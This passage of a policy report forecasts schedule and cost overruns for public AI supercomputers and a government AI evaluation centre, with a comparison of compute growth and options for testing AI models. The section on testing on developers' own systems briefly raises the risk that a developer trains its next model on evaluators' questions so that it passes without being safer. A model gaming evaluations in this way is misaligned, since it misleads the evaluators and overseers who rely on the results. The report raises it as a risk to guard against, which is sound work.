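The instrument costs come from the earlier GAO audit, in which 30 of 53 NASA projects stayed below a 15% overrun. That count doesn't include the size of the other 23 overruns, so the P80 is at least 15%, but its exact value is unknown. The times come from the four projects that completed development during GAO's latest audit. One was 3 months early, and the others were 34, 36 and 45 months late. Only two of the four are science instruments. The others are a crew capsule and an experimental aircraft.

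The six finished public computers opened roughly 8, 10, 12, 16, 18 and more than 36 months late. Frontier's 16-month delay is measured from the end of the year in which its supplier promised delivery, and Aurora's is measured from its revised promise. The P50 is the third value, about 12 months, and the P80 is the fifth, about 18 months. These delays run to the opening date, so adding a separate commissioning delay would count it twice.

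The P80 differs by 37 months depending on whether the reference class is public computers or British IT, a gap slightly longer than the whole planned build. Averaging the two can't settle a difference that large, because the classes cover different kinds of work.

Public computers are the best reference class for the machine and its commissioning because they have the same suppliers, acceptance tests and type of public buyer. Six cases are very few, but it is somewhat reassuring that the stage-by-stage forecast is only three months longer at both percentiles.

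DOE's ordinary construction projects are a suitable comparison for the building, power and cooling. The electrical expansion at Argonne, the power line in Nevada and the digital infrastructure at Livermore all came in at or below their baselines. These projects resemble the £200 million building much more than NASA's spacecraft projects do.

The IT class should apply only to the part of the budget for software that schedules jobs, manages accounts and keeps users' data separate. A 130% overrun on £80 million of software and integration would add £104 million. The same overrun on the full £680 million would add £884 million, most of it for buildings and processors that have little in common with a software project. Budzier and Flyvbjerg's data support this distinction, since 14% of the IT infrastructure projects in their sample overran by more than 25%, compared with 26% of projects using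 standard software.

Software can still delay the whole machine, as it did on ARCHER2, so it can cause much of the delay even when it takes up little of the budget. But the British IT schedule figures come from only 36 projects, and the larger international sample gives a P80 of 62 months, which is much closer to the record of public computers.

Large instruments are the right comparison only for parts that nobody has run at full scale before. A satellite needs exhaustive testing because engineers can't repair most of it after launch, whereas they can replace a faulty processor in a computer in an afternoon. If the buyer chose novel chips for the whole machine, the delays of 34 to 45 months in NASA's late projects would be a serious warning. Aurora, which depended on a new processor, missed even its revised date by about that much.

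On balance, the facility should have a budget of about £950 million and an expected opening in late 2032. Even if the government never cancels it, there is a one-in-five risk that it opens after January 2034. How far it trails the frontier labs when it opens will depend on both the opening date and the labs' progress.

### The evaluation centre

The second project has its own assumptions.

1. The government approves and funds the centre in January 2027, and plans a full opening 24 months later, in January 2029.
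2. Full opening means that 200 specialists are in post and the secure room is working.
3. The plan allows for 100 recruits a year and nobody leaving.
4. In practice, 15% of the staff in post at the start of each year leave during it.
5. The room takes 6 months to find and design, then 18 months to build, fit out and get through security checks.

The staff forecast can use the growth of the British institute, which went from one researcher to about 105 to 190 technical staff in three years. If a body starts with almost no staff, hires the same number of people each year and loses 15% of its staff annually, after three years it has 2.57 times its annual number of hires (1 + 0.85 + 0.85²). The institute's growth is therefore consistent with hiring between 41 and 74 specialists a year.

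| Specialists hired each year | In post after 24 months | Months to reach 200 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the centre's plan) | 185 | 26 | March 2029 |
| 74 (the institute, highest) | 137 | 39 | April 2030 |
| 60 (assumed for the forecast) | 111 | 51 | April 2031 |
| 41 (the institute, lowest) | 76 | 97 | February 2035 |

This forecast uses a hiring rate of 60 people a year, slightly above the middle of the institute's range, because a later centre should be able to copy the institute's methods and training. At the optimistic end of the range, the centre would still be 15 months late. At the pessimistic end, it would take more than eight years, because departures would by then offset most of the hiring.

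Small changes in government staffing policy matter a great deal. If the centre hires 60 people a year but none in its third year, it reaches 200 staff after 68 months instead of 51, so a 12-month freeze causes about 16 months of delay. A public technical body can also lose more than 15% of its staff. NASA lost nearly 22% of its civil servants in 2025, mostly because the government was reducing its workforce, and 25 of its 36 major projects reported effects.

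The premises are much easier to forecast. In the transport department's buildings data, the median schedule overrun (P50) is 5% and the 80th percentile (P80) is 68%, so 18 months of work would take 19 months at P50 and 30 at P80. Adding 6 months to find and design the room, it would be ready after 25 months at P50 and 36 at P80. Using British buildings alone would give 29 months at P80, but only 12 of them have schedule data, and the consultancy that compiled the figures advises using the international data for classes with fewer than 20 projects. Neither sample consists of secure computer rooms, so the security checks could take longer than the buildings data imply.

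The centre opens fully when both the staff and the room are ready, and in nearly every case hiring takes longer than preparing the room. At 60 recruits a year, the room could be more than two years late without delaying full opening. The room's P80 of 36 months would set the opening date only if the centre hired at least 78 specialists a year, which is more than the highest rate consistent with the British institute's growth. If recruits need security clearance before they can start, full opening will be later still. A six-month clearance for everyone, which is a guess, would put it at 57 months, in October 2031.

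The result reverses under a less ambitious definition of opening, in which the centre needs only 50 specialists to begin secure work. It would have them after 10 months but would then wait until month 25 for the room, by which time it would employ about 115 people. The forecast date for the first secure tests therefore comes from the building record, while the date for the full programme comes from the hiring record.

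Cancellation is the hardest part of this forecast to quantify. None of the three bodies that Britain, the United States and the EU set up in 2023 and 2024 has closed. By the same calculation as for the 11 successful projects, no closures among three bodies is compatible with a true closure rate of up to 63%. The record therefore provides almost no evidence about the risk of cancellation, and a figure such as 10% would have to rest on judgement about the politics of the country concerned.

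## What a delay costs when the frontier is moving

A public computer that opens late is as fast as it would have been on time, but the frontier labs' computers have grown in the meantime. Suppose the largest frontier facility will have capacity F on the day the public one should open, and a government plans to build a share s of that. If frontier capacity grows by a factor g each year, it reaches F × g^d after a delay of d years, so the public facility opens with

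share = (s × F) ÷ (F × g^d) = s × g^(−d)

If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, it grows eightfold (4^1.5) during an 18-month delay. A facility planned at 8% of the frontier would then open at 1%.

A buyer who hasn't yet ordered the chips can spend the same money on newer ones. If compute per pound improves by a factor p each year,

share = s × (p ÷ g)^d

With p = 1.4, the same facility opens at 1.7% of the frontier, so the loss is about fivefold instead of eightfold.

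Most projects lose some time before the order and some after it. Let a be the years lost before the buyer fixes the choice of chips, and b the years lost afterwards:

share = s × p^a ÷ g^(a + b)

A month lost before the order costs less than a month lost after it, because the buyer at least gets newer chips in return.

### Current growth rates

The values 4 and 1.4 are illustrative. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. At those rates, an 18-month delay divides the share by about 11 if the chips are already on order, and by about 6 if they aren't.

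Growth in training compute overstates how fast the labs' facilities are growing, because part of it comes from running them for longer, which a public team can also do with its machine. Epoch AI found in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that training runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute by 1.4 leaves growth of about 3.6 times a year from everything else.

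Other measures give similar or lower growth rates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power rose about 17-fold in two years, or 4.1-fold a year. Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) reports that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year over the longer period since 2019.

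| What is growing | Growth per year (g) | Loss from 18 months, chips already ordered | Loss from 18 months, newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training a frontier model | 5 | 11-fold | 6.1-fold |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4.1 | 8.3-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Largest AI data centre, since 2024 | 3.3 | 5.9-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Leading AI supercomputers, since 2019 | 2.5 | 4.0-fold | 2.2-fold |

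The record data centre is the fairest comparison for a single public facility, so the calculations below use 3.3 unless they give another figure.

The benefit of newer chips is less dependable than an average of 1.49 suggests. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66, and its data show that the gains come in spurts. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, so a buyer who waited through that period gained little. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

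Isambard-AI shows what a buyer can lose by ordering early. When the University of Bristol signed its contract in late 2023, H100-class chips were the usual choice. By the third quarter of 2025, when the full machine opened, Nvidia's GB300 gave about 2.8 times as much performance per dollar as H100-class chips had when Bristol ordered. Bristol would have had to open the machine later to use the newer chips.

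For the £750 million facility in the worked forecast, about a third of the average delay comes before the contract. If an 18-month delay splits the same way, with 6 months before the order and 12 after, the share falls 4.9-fold. That is closer to the 5.9-fold loss with no new chips than to the 3.3-fold loss when the whole delay comes before the order.

### Two British machines

Because of its 18-month delay, ARCHER2 opened as the 22nd fastest computer in the world instead of the 13th. The National Audit Office reported in March 2026 that the machine had since fallen to 88th, and by June it was 107th (TOP500, 2026).

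Ranks can't be converted into shares, because a drop of nine places can mean a small or a large loss of share. The ranking also measures performance in high-precision arithmetic, which AI rarely needs. Dawn, the Cambridge machine in the AI Research Resource, was 111th in June, four places below ARCHER2, although Dawn has AI chips and ARCHER2 has none. TOP500 also reported that turnover in the ranking fell to a historic low in November 2026, while the largest AI data centres were growing severalfold each year.

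Isambard-AI is a better test for AI computing. Its 5,448 chips are similar to Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI uses as the unit for measuring the labs' compute. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Assuming OpenAI's capacity grew smoothly between those dates, the full Isambard-AI machine would have had 2.2% of OpenAI's compute if it had opened in August 2024, during the summer that ministers had announced. It opened in August 2025, when it had 0.5%. The one-year delay reduced its size relative to OpenAI by about three-quarters, even though all its chips worked as promised.

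OpenAI's figures are estimates, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the end of 2025. The 0.5% could therefore change somewhat, but the fall would still be large.

### Why a short life makes delay worse

ARCHER2 opened late but was still due to run for its full five years. The delay moved those five years later, so the machine missed the period when it would have been most competitive.

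The same formula shows how much of a machine's life that period is worth. Add up the machine's share of the frontier over a life of L years, and the fraction that falls in the first m years is

(1 − g^(−m)) ÷ (1 − g^(−L))

For a computer with a five-year life, 83% of the total falls in the first 18 months. If the computer opens 18 months late, it loses nearly all of that 83%. Running it for an extra 18 months at the end recovers almost nothing, because its share is tiny by then.

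A telescope falls behind much more slowly. If rival instruments pull ahead by 5% a year (an invented figure) and the telescope works for 30 years, it does only 9% of its total useful work in the first 18 months. After a delay of that length, most of the work would still be to come.

Suppliers also become unwilling to support old computers, as the National Audit Office notes, so a machine that arrives late can't always stay in service longer to make up the time. But the 83% applies only to work that depends on being close to the frontier. A climate model needs the same number of calculations however large OpenAI's data centres are. How much a delay sets back AI safety therefore depends on which work the facility is for.

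### What keeping pace would take

A public programme has to expand by a factor of g each year to hold a constant share of the frontier. Chips improve by a factor of p each year, so the programme's spending has to grow by a factor of g ÷ p, or about 2.2, annually. A government that spent £400 million on computers in the first year would need to spend about £4.3 billion in the fourth.

No European government has planned anything like this. Britain aims to expand the AI Research Resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030, which means growing about 1.8 times a year from 2025. Even if every machine opens on time, the resource's share of the frontier would fall about 19-fold over those five years if the frontier keeps growing at its recent rate, or fivefold if it grows at the slower rate since 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities' share of AI supercomputer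 performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to 15% in 2025. Delays worsen that decline, but the main cause is that companies are spending far more.

Safety work rarely needs a constant share. The table compares four tasks, assuming that each of Isambard-AI's chips can do 10^15 calculations a second and that training achieves 40% of that rate.

| Task | What it needs | On Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model the size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 calculations | About 7 years on the whole machine |
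| A training experiment at 1% of that scale | 5 × 10^24 calculations | About 27 days on the whole machine |
| Studying the internals of a downloaded model with a trillion parameters | At least 13 chips to hold it in memory | Less than 1% of the machine |
| Running a cyber test 12 times on the developer's computers | About $2,000 in fees | None |

xAI's Grok 4 is the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. Isambard-AI would reach retirement before it finished repeating it. An EU gigafactory with 100,000 chips of the same kind could do it in about five months, but three years of growth at the current rate would make a frontier run 125 times larger by then. Money is an equally firm barrier. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing for research and training at $4.1 billion in 2025 alone, about four times the whole budget of the Edinburgh supercomputer.

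Safety research covers a wide range of work, and Epoch AI separates research from serving customers but doesn't give a figure for safety research. The 1% experiment therefore stands in for a study that trains models with and without some method. If the study has to stay at 1% of the frontier to be convincing, it needs five times as much compute each year. The 27 days would grow to about 130 days after one year and nearly two years after two. A delayed public machine would soon be too slow for this kind of research.

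A delay affects research on a model's internals much less. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a thousand gigabytes, so holding it requires 13 standard H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A real project would need more for its working data, but one machine would still have room for many projects. Researchers can only do this work on models they can download. The best of those trail closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and a faster public computer wouldn't remove that lag.

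Evaluating a model through its developer's own service needs hardly any public compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It also notes that much of the progress on hard tests has come from using more expensive models, so testing the newest model on the hardest tasks won't necessarily get cheaper.

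### Delivery dates and forecasts of AI progress

Missing the period when AI evaluation is most urgent may matter more than falling behind in compute. The timing of that period is very uncertain, and one prominent forecast has just moved its estimate much earlier.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for its "AI 2027" scenario. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about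 twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

The slower forecasts are older. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* argued that automating all AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend, and treated 2033 as a more serious possibility. The post predates the acceleration of 2026, so it is useful here as a description of a slower world but has little weight as a current estimate.

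Three dates from these forecasts give quite different verdicts on the same projects:

- End of 2027. The Edinburgh supercomputer opens to researchers in early 2028 and the EU gigafactories later still, so neither is ready even if it is on time. Only existing machines, and any that open within the next year, can help beforehand.
- Mid-2029. Edinburgh has well over a year of use if it keeps to its schedule, and almost none if it is 18 months late.
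- End of 2033. The worked example's £750 million facility is ready about a year early at its median date, and just misses at its P80.

A delay matters most when the critical date falls between the planned opening and the actual one. If AI moves as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect, shortening a project from five years to four does little for the period before 2028, so new buildings have to be justified by what governments will need afterwards. That need may be large, because someone will still have to check later AI systems.

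Whichever of these three dates is right, evaluation staff who can start now are useful, and a public facility will trail the labs. The size of the gap is less certain, because AI that speeds up research could widen the gap in ability without any extra chips. A deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues want, could reduce g and give late facilities time to be useful.

The forecast has been unstable. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Less than three months later, AI was progressing at a pace to which even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. A government can't redesign a five-year project every time such a forecast changes, but it can ask whether the project would still be worth building if the fast forecast proved right.

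### Is compute the right thing to count?

Comparing public compute with OpenAI's total makes public research look further behind than it is, because OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. If 1% of the research half went to safety (a guess), that would be about 8,700 H100s, only 1.6 times the capacity of Isambard-AI. That ratio understates the gap, though, because most of Isambard-AI's users work on other things. If safety researchers got a tenth of its time, OpenAI would have 16 times as much compute for safety as they did. Reserving more of the machine for them would help as much as avoiding many months of delay.

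Older machines also stay useful. Texas's Frontera, from 2019, and Munich's SuperMUC-NG, from 2018, were still in TOP500's June 2026 ranking, close to ARCHER2. For work that needs a fixed number of calculations, a delay before the machine is ordered can have some benefit, since 18 months of chip improvements buy 1.8 times the capacity for the same price. But researchers have to wait, and some will have left the field or finished their doctorates by then.

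Electricity limits how long an old machine is worth keeping. TOP500 lists a French computer from 2021 and a Finnish one from 2026 with almost the same measured speed. The French machine draws 5 megawatts and the Finnish one 0.4. Part of the difference comes from the Finnish machine's graphics processors, which help only with programs written for them, as most AI programs are.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the frontier keeps growing at its recent rate. Epoch AI points out that the top labs' computing has grown faster than the world's total AI computing supply because the labs have taken a larger share of it. Once they have most of that supply, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI considers it natural to expect that an industry this large can't keep growing three- or fourfold a year.

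Construction plans already suggest some slowing in frontier growth. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of about 2.2 times a year, well below the recent 3.3, though outsiders may have missed a larger site. At 2.2, an 18-month delay divides a public facility's share by 1.8 if it buys newer chips, and by 3.3 if it doesn't. If frontier growth fell to 1.49 times a year, the rate at which chips improve, a delay before the order would not reduce the facility's share, but an 18-month delay after it would still cut the share by nearly half.

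## Ways to shorten delivery or avoid building

Governments have more control over approvals than over construction. In the worked forecast for a £750 million facility, the wait for a contract ranges from 9 to 36 months. If ministers could guarantee a contract after nine months, the median opening date would move from October 2032 to April 2032, and the P80 from January 2034 to October 2032. Preventing every construction delay would bring the P80 forward by the same amount, but nobody knows how to do that.

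A facility that orders earlier also gets older chips. At recent growth rates, saving six months before the order multiplies the facility's share of frontier capacity by about 1.5, compared with 1.8 for saving six months after the order.

### Faster approval and steadier money

Britain's best example of a quick approval is the National Quantum Computing Centre, which the government set up in 2020 after experts warned of a "closing window of opportunity" for Britain to keep its advantage in the field. The National Audit Office found that officials adapted their usual spending approvals so some works could start early. They also wrote the business case in phases, with a clear scope for the centre's first five years and only indicative aims and costs for later years.

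Phasing lets a government approve the part of a project it understands and postpone the rest. The National Audit Office thinks phasing could have helped the John Innes Centre upgrade. But a research council that wants its project funded has a reason to ask for everything at once.

Early approval shortened the first stage of the quantum centre project, but construction was still delayed. The centre took laboratory space in a nearby building to limit the effect of the delay, and changed one laboratory's specification to take advantage of an unexpected technical advance. The National Audit Office doesn't say how many months were gained or lost, so the case supports the method but doesn't show how much time a forecaster should subtract.

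For a computing facility, the most useful early step is probably to buy a power supply, as Edinburgh had already done. UKRI's Infrastructure Fund has provided £66 million for preliminary work on 15 projects, about £4.4 million each, before deciding whether to fund them fully. In December 2025 UKRI dropped four projects that it had approved and announced, after spending relatively small sums preparing them. Spending little at first limits what the government loses if a project doesn't go ahead, but it also makes the project easier to cancel.

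Steady funding addresses that risk. The quantum centre's ten-year budget of at least £287 million protects it from the spending reviews that decide most research budgets every few years. In return, ministers give up the freedom to move the money. That matters little at about £29 million a year, but the Edinburgh supercomputer will cost about five times as much for each year of its working life, so a similar commitment there would restrict ministers more. A long budget also doesn't remove every constraint, as the centre's hiring freeze showed.

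The guarantee also leaves less money for other projects. UKRI had judged that it needed to spend about £470 million a year on large new infrastructure, but it has allocated an average of £265 million a year for the four years from 2026. It dropped the four projects partly to fund others it considered more important, including the National Cryogenic Facility. If ministers protected several AI facilities in the same way, researchers in other fields would lose more projects.

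Lord Willetts, a former science minister, proposed a broader change in a February 2024 review of DSIT's approvals. He wanted fewer, shorter business cases, each covering a whole programme and letting its managers spend on anything that served its aims. Managers could then take more risks on individual projects without endangering the programme. DSIT has since issued a template that limits the main body of a business case to 12 pages. Some of the material it removes was of little use, because UKRI's decision-makers rely mainly on scientific merit rather than the cost-benefit ratios that teams spend a long time calculating.

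Programme approval suits computing because supercomputers need replacing about every five years. A ten-year programme could get one approval instead of one for each machine. But the Treasury would be agreeing to pay for computers that nobody has designed, and UKRI's habit of fixing budgets too early has already caused problems. A reasonable compromise is to approve the programme once and release the money for each machine when its design is mature. None of this would have solved the lack of funding for Britain's first exascale project.

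### Fewer independent reviews

The United States is trying to save time by checking projects less. In March 2025 the Energy Secretary ordered changes to how DOE oversees construction at its laboratories. GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* examined these changes in July 2026. Senior officials could delegate approval decisions on projects costing up to $300 million, instead of $50 million. Those projects would be exempt from most of the independent reviews that DOE's rules require. Projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion would be reviewed only at certain decision points, and nothing would change for larger ones. Of the 80 active projects at the affected sites, 66 cost less than $1 billion.

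By March 2026 DOE had put the formal rule change on hold, but some of its offices had already acted. The Office of Science had given laboratory directors the power to approve the next stages of 20 projects, including a $150 million supercomputer project at Lawrence Berkeley. NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, declined to do the same. Its lawyers had advised that only federal employees may make such decisions, and laboratory directors work for contractors.

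Office of Science officials expect delegation to save time because the directors already review the same documents. That is plausible for approvals, but it is less clear how dropping the annual peer reviews, in which outside experts examine a project's progress, would speed up construction. Those reviews take place between approvals, so a project doesn't normally have to wait for one before moving to its next stage. However, NNSA officials told GAO that badly coordinated reviews can cause significant delays. The Office of Science had no estimate of how much time or money delegation would save.

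GAO warns that fewer reviews could make cost and schedule estimates less reliable and let problems go unnoticed for longer. In 2008 it found that frequent peer reviews had contributed to the Office of Science's success, and a year later it removed the office from its list of high-risk programmes. By contrast, NNSA concluded that poor oversight of the contractor was partly why it discovered the overruns at the Uranium Processing Facility late. The Office of Science has gone furthest in delegating approvals and has DOE's best record. Its reviews may be one reason for that record, though this evidence doesn't prove that reviews cause projects to succeed.

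A small increase in the risk of long delays could cancel out the time saved by dropping reviews. Suppose dropping them would save two months on the facility in the worked forecast. The average saving falls to zero if doing so also turns a 6-month construction delay into a 30-month one in 8.3% of such projects (0.083 × 24 = 2). Nobody could detect a change that small in a group of 20 projects.

The 20 delegated projects won't provide a fair test of delegation. The Office of Science kept control of eight other projects of similar size, some because they were performing badly or were technically complex, so the delegated ones should do better even if delegation has no effect. Sixteen of the 20 had started or finished construction by January 2026, which leaves few approvals to speed up. GAO wants DOE to set measurable goals for the change. DOE may struggle to carry out even the reviews that remain,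 because its project management office lost about 60% of its staff in 2025, according to a separate GAO report on energy demonstration projects.

### Partnerships with chip and cloud companies

A partnership with companies can shorten the wait for public money if the companies pay for the computer, and the wait for chips if the chipmaker is a partner. On 28 October 2025 DOE announced a partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle to build two AI computers, Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne, near Chicago. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors and Solstice would have 100,000.

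Argonne National Laboratory said in *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* that work on Equinox would begin immediately, with delivery in 2026. Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, gave the delivery date as the first half of that year. Solstice had no delivery date. Oracle was to give DOE's researchers immediate access to its cloud computers while they waited for the new machines.

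Equinox missed its target of the first half of 2026. In June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages", even though Equinox was to go into an existing building. In July, a page from the laboratory's computing facility, ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, described them as in the "early stages of development". DOE is building several computers for the Genesis Mission, the American programme to speed up science with AI. On 20 November, Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, described a machine at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, as the first of these computers to go live, which implies that Equinox was not yet running. Argonne may have received some of the hardware by then, but researchers probably won't be using Equinox before 2027.

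Solstice seems to be much further away. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they could help it build and use a centre with 100,000 processors. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nvidia had agreed to supply processors, but that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment in its first 18 months. Smith doesn't mention Solstice or Oracle, so this could be a separate project, but the size and site are the same. If it is Solstice, the laboratory was still looking for investors nine months after the project was announced.

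Oak Ridge's Lux machine shows that a partnership can deliver faster. DOE ordered it just before the Argonne pair, so it took about 13 months from announcement to opening. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between DOE and the chipmaker AMD. It entered the list of the world's fastest computers at 14th, one place above Isambard-AI. One fast partnership and one slow one are not enough to show that partnerships are generally quicker than ordinary purchases.

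It is also unclear who will control the computing time at Argonne. NVIDIA (2025) presented Solstice as a machine for public researchers, while Argonne described a new model of "shared computing power between government and industry". In their announcements, neither organisation said how the hours would be divided. The July request invited outside organisations to use, co-fund or reserve capacity. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, noted that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice or where it would be.

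The financing will largely decide how the machine's time is divided between DOE's researchers and other customers. Investors who wanted to recover $6 billion over five years would need $1.2 billion a year, before electricity, staff or any profit. Either DOE pays a large part of that for its researchers' time, or other customers use most of the machine's time.

A minority share could still be worth having. If public researchers got 30% of a 100,000-processor machine (an invented figure), they could use 30,000 processors, more than five times as many as Isambard-AI has. But the contract would need to settle who gets priority when the machine is full. Safety researchers would also need a guarantee that the partners can't inspect or veto their experiments, because Nvidia and Oracle both sell to frontier labs.

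### Renting and reserving capacity

A government that rents existing computers avoids construction and commissioning, though it still has to agree a contract. Some companies provide capacity free. Microsoft has offered researchers in the Genesis Mission $40 million of cloud and AI credits over three years (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). If an H100-class chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent (an assumption), the credits would buy about 5.3 million chip-hours a year, or 11% of what Isambard-AI can supply. Burt calls Microsoft's contribution "a mere drop in the bucket". Donated capacity, including from NAIRR's private partners, lasts only as long as the donor chooses.

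Whether paid rental is cheaper than owning depends on how busy the owned machine would be:

break-even use = yearly cost of owning ÷ (rental price per hour × hours the machine can supply)

Isambard-AI will cost about £60 million a year over five years, including electricity and staff, and can supply up to 48 million chip-hours a year. At a rental price of £2 per chip-hour (another assumption), owning is cheaper at first if more than about 63% of those hours are used.

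Renting becomes more attractive over time because a renter can move to newer chips. If rental prices fall as fast as chips improve, £60 million a year would rent less computing than Isambard-AI supplies in the first two years, and more from the third. But cloud companies may not pass on those savings while chips are scarce. A government that rents also depends on the provider's prices and security, and owns none of the hardware when the contract ends.

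Reserving means paying for guaranteed capacity whether or not anyone uses it. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), urged Congress in May to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators for running frontier models. He compared it to America's Strategic Petroleum Reserve. His main example was Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Because the laboratory already had the machine, its researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely when the model became available.

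OpenAI has a commercial interest in this proposal, since it sells models that would run on the reserve. The letter gives no size or cost for the reserve, so Congress can't use it to judge how much capacity would be enough.

Independent evidence supports Lehane's account of the problem more than his solution. The National Audit Office shares his concern about slow infrastructure, but it recommends better planning and faster decisions. Europe's gigafactory plan shows that reserved capacity needs reliable funding, which the EU has yet to secure for most of its share.

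The comparison with oil is also weak because chips, unlike oil, become less useful in storage. If performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, chips bought three years ago provide less than a third of the computing that the same money would buy today. Lehane acknowledges differences and asks for "refreshable" capacity, which means paying for it repeatedly. A less wasteful reserve would let researchers use the machines every day and let officials take them over in an emergency. A takeover would cut off researchers at short notice, which could ruin a long experiment.

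Reserving space in an unfinished data centre doesn't avoid construction delays, since the customer has to wait for the builder.

### Testing on developers' own systems

Evaluators can avoid nearly all building by testing models on the developers' own computers. In the worked forecast, the evaluation centre's first 50 specialists wait 15 months for a secure room, but they could start testing in the meantime if they had access to developers' systems. The British institute needed only four days for its pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

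Evaluators give up some independence in return, because the developer controls which version of the model they test, which safeguards are on and how much of its inner workings they can see. Evaluators can partly check this by repeating a sample of their tests on the public version after release. A large difference in the results would need explaining, though safeguards added later might account for it.

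Confidentiality is a problem for both evaluators and developers. Unless the agreement prevents it, a developer can record the evaluators' questions and train its next model on them, which could then do well on the test without being any safer. Evaluators can guard against this by withholding some questions. They also can't send classified material to a company's ordinary servers, because a detailed question about a weapon may reveal what the government knows. Developers want to protect unreleased products and may insist on agreements that limit what evaluators can publish.

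Access under a voluntary agreement can also end, as it did for the British institute in September 2026. A legal right to access makes this less likely but takes time to establish. Even after the EU's rules took effect, the EU's AI Office had to wait a year for the power to enforce them.

A British law might not have prevented the September interruption, because the interruption began with a request from the White House. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. Developers can also voluntarily provide things that a law may not secure, such as help from their engineers. A sensible arrangement would combine a legal right to basic access with a voluntary agreement for the rest.

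### Matching the options to the work

Long-term public research is the strongest case for owning computers. A study that trains several versions of a model may take months, and other researchers may want to repeat it years later, so researchers need to know that the machine will stay available. Programme approval and a long-term budget would help most, because the machines need regular replacement. Renting can cover the gap between an old machine and a late successor. A partnership could also work if the government settles the public share of computing hours before construction starts, because its bargaining power falls after that.

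Urgent evaluation depends far more on people and access to models than on buildings. If a developer plans to release a model next month, no change to construction or approval rules will produce a new facility in time. A government would do better to hire evaluators, secure a legal right to test models, and rent a few chips for testing those that anyone can download. Reserving a large amount of computing for this work would be wasteful, since tests on developers' systems need little of it.

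Classified testing requires a government-controlled computer, but it can be small. A few hundred H100-class chips could run several copies of a trillion-parameter model and leave room for experiments. Fitting out a room at an existing secure site should take much less time than building a national supercomputer. A frontier lab has already let the US government run its model on a machine at Los Alamos, a classified laboratory, although for research and not testing.

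Cloud companies can also install and run their own equipment inside a customer's building, which Lockwood thinks is the plan for Equinox. This might speed up the purchase, but the company's staff would need security clearance to maintain the equipment. With either arrangement, the developer can't cut off a model once the government has a copy, but the copy will be out of date within months. The agreement therefore has to cover later models, or the government will again have to ask for access to each one.
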